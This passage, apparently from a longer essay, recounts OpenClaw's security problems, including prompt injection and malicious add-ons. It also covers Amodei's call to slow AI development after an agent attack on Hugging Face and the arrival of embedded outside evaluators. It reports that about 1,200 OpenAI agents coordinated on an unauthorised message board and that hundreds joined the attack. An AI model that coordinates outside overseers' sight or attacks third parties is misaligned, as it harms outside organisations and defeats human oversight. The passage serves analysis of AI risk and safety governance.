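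Roytburg (2026) reported in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* that by early February more than 145,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and that it had drawn two million visitors in one week. Steinberger still did most of the development himself, using four to ten AI agents at a time. In January he made about 6,600 changes to the code, or over 200 a day, which is far more than one person can review carefully.

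When the project took off, it was called Clawdbot, which sounded like Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic asked him to change the name. He switched to Moltbot and a few days later to OpenClaw. During the changeover, people involved with cryptocurrency briefly hijacked his accounts. He was handling legal and security matters himself, and Roytburg reports that he nearly deleted the project. By then, deleting it would not have stopped it, because many users had copies of the code and could have kept running it without the person best able to fix it. He had only a few weeks in which he could have withdrawn the agent from public use.

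Security researchers soon found serious problems. At the end of January the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations visible from the public internet. Another researcher found a flaw that let a malicious web page take over a user's agent after a single click. The firm Koi Security checked about 2,900 add-ons that users had shared and found 341 malicious ones. OpenClaw was also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in an email or web page and the agent obeys them as if its owner had written them. Other AI agents share this weakness, and nobody knows how to remove it completely.

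Steinberger used the announcement of the name OpenClaw to answer his critics. He thanked the security researchers, called security his top priority and listed 34 security-related changes. He also admitted that the whole industry had yet to solve prompt injection. The documentation warned users that no setup was perfectly secure. In February he arranged for VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files for malware, to scan the add-ons. Fame made the flaws dangerous, because attackers rarely bother with software that nobody uses, but it also attracted experts who found many of the flaws within weeks.

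Moltbook, a site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in late January, led to more talk of a singularity. AI agents posted manifestos and debated consciousness there, and Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". The security company Wiz then discovered that anyone could read and alter the site's database. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, and the site could not check whether a post came from an agent or a person.

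OpenClaw shared one feature with a seed AI, in that each agent could read and rewrite its own source code. Steinberger said he had built self-modifying software almost without planning to. But the agent could change only the program around the language model, not the model that did the reasoning, which another company had trained.

On 15 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. He had been losing up to $10,000 a month on servers, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had approached him personally. He chose OpenAI for access to its latest technology. Critics asked whether he was selling out, because OpenClaw had let people run an assistant on their own computers instead of handing their data to a large company. He replied that the project would move to an independent foundation with OpenAI's support. A foundation can pay for security reviews and refuse to publish an unsafe version,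 though one that depends on a single sponsor may be reluctant to displease it.

In March Meta bought Moltbook, and Nvidia announced software that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox and limits what it can reach. The software made available the most obvious safeguard that OpenClaw had lacked when Steinberger showed it to the public about ten weeks earlier. OpenClaw was still popular and under active development that spring.

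Someone else would probably have released a similar agent in 2026. Steinberger's wait from April to November suggests that the large companies were in less of a hurry than he had expected, perhaps because they would have been held responsible for any damage. If so, his fame exposed thousands of users to these risks some months before a more cautious product would have reached them. Because of his fame, developers also learned what goes wrong with such agents while the agents were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, so later products may be safer.

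His choices clearly affected the security of the people who installed OpenClaw. That is not enough to support the safety claim in the power of one argument, which concerns the goals of systems far more capable than people. Nvidia's sandbox restricts an agent from outside but does not change the goals of the model inside it. So far there is no sign that OpenClaw changed how any laboratory trains its models.

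### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei had helped to develop GPT-2 before he co-founded Anthropic. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down for two reasons. The first was that AI was helping to build its own successors, and progress had been drastically faster since about that summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which ran a popular site for sharing AI models. Redwood Research, a safety organisation that investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

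He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He saw current models as different, and believed that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

If critical capabilities were one year away at the present speed, delaying them by a year would require the leading companies to work at half speed for two years. If Anthropic slowed down but an equally advanced rival did not, the date would hardly change. The plan therefore depended on how others responded, and Amodei committed Anthropic to only the first step regardless of their response.

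| Proposed step | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access at every leading company | METR working inside Anthropic since October; a matching promise from OpenAI |
| Common safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries | A voluntary White House accord on outside evaluation; limits on pace still only proposals |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | A hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents |

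Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said that OpenAI would admit such evaluators too. Musk also backed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal tests.

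The message also changed as reporters passed it on. A second article, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, described the incident as part of a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, which makes the victim sound like a partner. In 1999, Yudkowsky had advised writers to produce texts that would survive careless retelling.

Anthropic kept its own commitment in under five weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR can publish its assessments without approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of its models' design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level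 access* adds that METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Critics doubted that this was enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised both companies for letting evaluators in but thought the access fell short of what they had promised. He explained that even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

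Development has not visibly slowed. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This does not show that Anthropic broke its word, because Amodei published his essay while METR was still working on the study, and much of the speed-up had already happened by then. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the study's heavy redactions partly by arguing that explaining what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Szilard reasoned the same way about graphite, though he was not also protecting a company's commercial secrets.

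Later that month OpenAI published figures on how its models' ability to predict text had improved, and proposed that companies use such figures to measure their pace. That would make a slowdown easier to verify. But OpenAI had also recently released two new models, and Google had a well-received new one, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*.

Much of what followed the essay had already begun before Amodei wrote it. He linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the website of an open letter of the same name from AI company employees. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* welcomed the letter as a major landmark and gave most of the credit to Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. It also said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI protest groups had been working towards such a moment. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI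 in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Outside evaluators were also gaining access. Weeks before Altman's promise, OpenAI had given Redwood Research more than a thousand unredacted transcripts for its investigation. METR had spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. On 29 September Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, wrote that it had spent a couple of months moving towards work as an embedded evaluator. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) mainly argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. The attack had made this argument hard to ignore regardless of what Amodei wrote.

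Anthropic would therefore probably have admitted evaluators within a year or so without the essay. The essay's clearest separate effect was on OpenAI, because Altman's promise followed Amodei's proposal so closely. But OpenAI had just had the summer's worst incident, so it already had strong reasons to make a similar promise. A fair guess is that the essay brought embedded evaluators forward by a few months at Anthropic, and perhaps at OpenAI too, and made the promise more embarrassing to drop. Embedded evaluators improve safety only if they find problems in time and somebody acts on them.

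Some evidence suggests that outsiders with access will say unwelcome things. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR had arranged its study with Anthropic earlier in the year, so her remark can't be credited to the essay.

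Amodei makes a larger claim for the power of example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he wrote that Anthropic's founders had hoped their company would make AI less dangerous across the whole industry than it would otherwise have been. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

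A good reputation can change rivals' behaviour in this way even if they do not share Anthropic's values. The evidence comes from Amodei, who could not see what else was happening inside those companies. Mowshowitz also worried that candidates may praise a practice in the hope of getting a job at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it.

Amodei admitted that a company's example works better when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has listed actions by Anthropic that seem to conflict with its message. They include deals for $500 billion of computing and a new safety policy that drops its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was low enough. Amodei responded by citing decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, such as delaying its Mythos model and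 aggressively filtering requests about biology. Mowshowitz recounts the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and accepts that the losses were substantial, but he thinks other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of these decisions.

The essay is also weak evidence of what a small project could do. Amodei already ran one of the most advanced AI companies, and other company heads had to take a position on what he proposed. When Steinberger became famous, he had no safety team for evaluators to join and no lead he could offer to give up.
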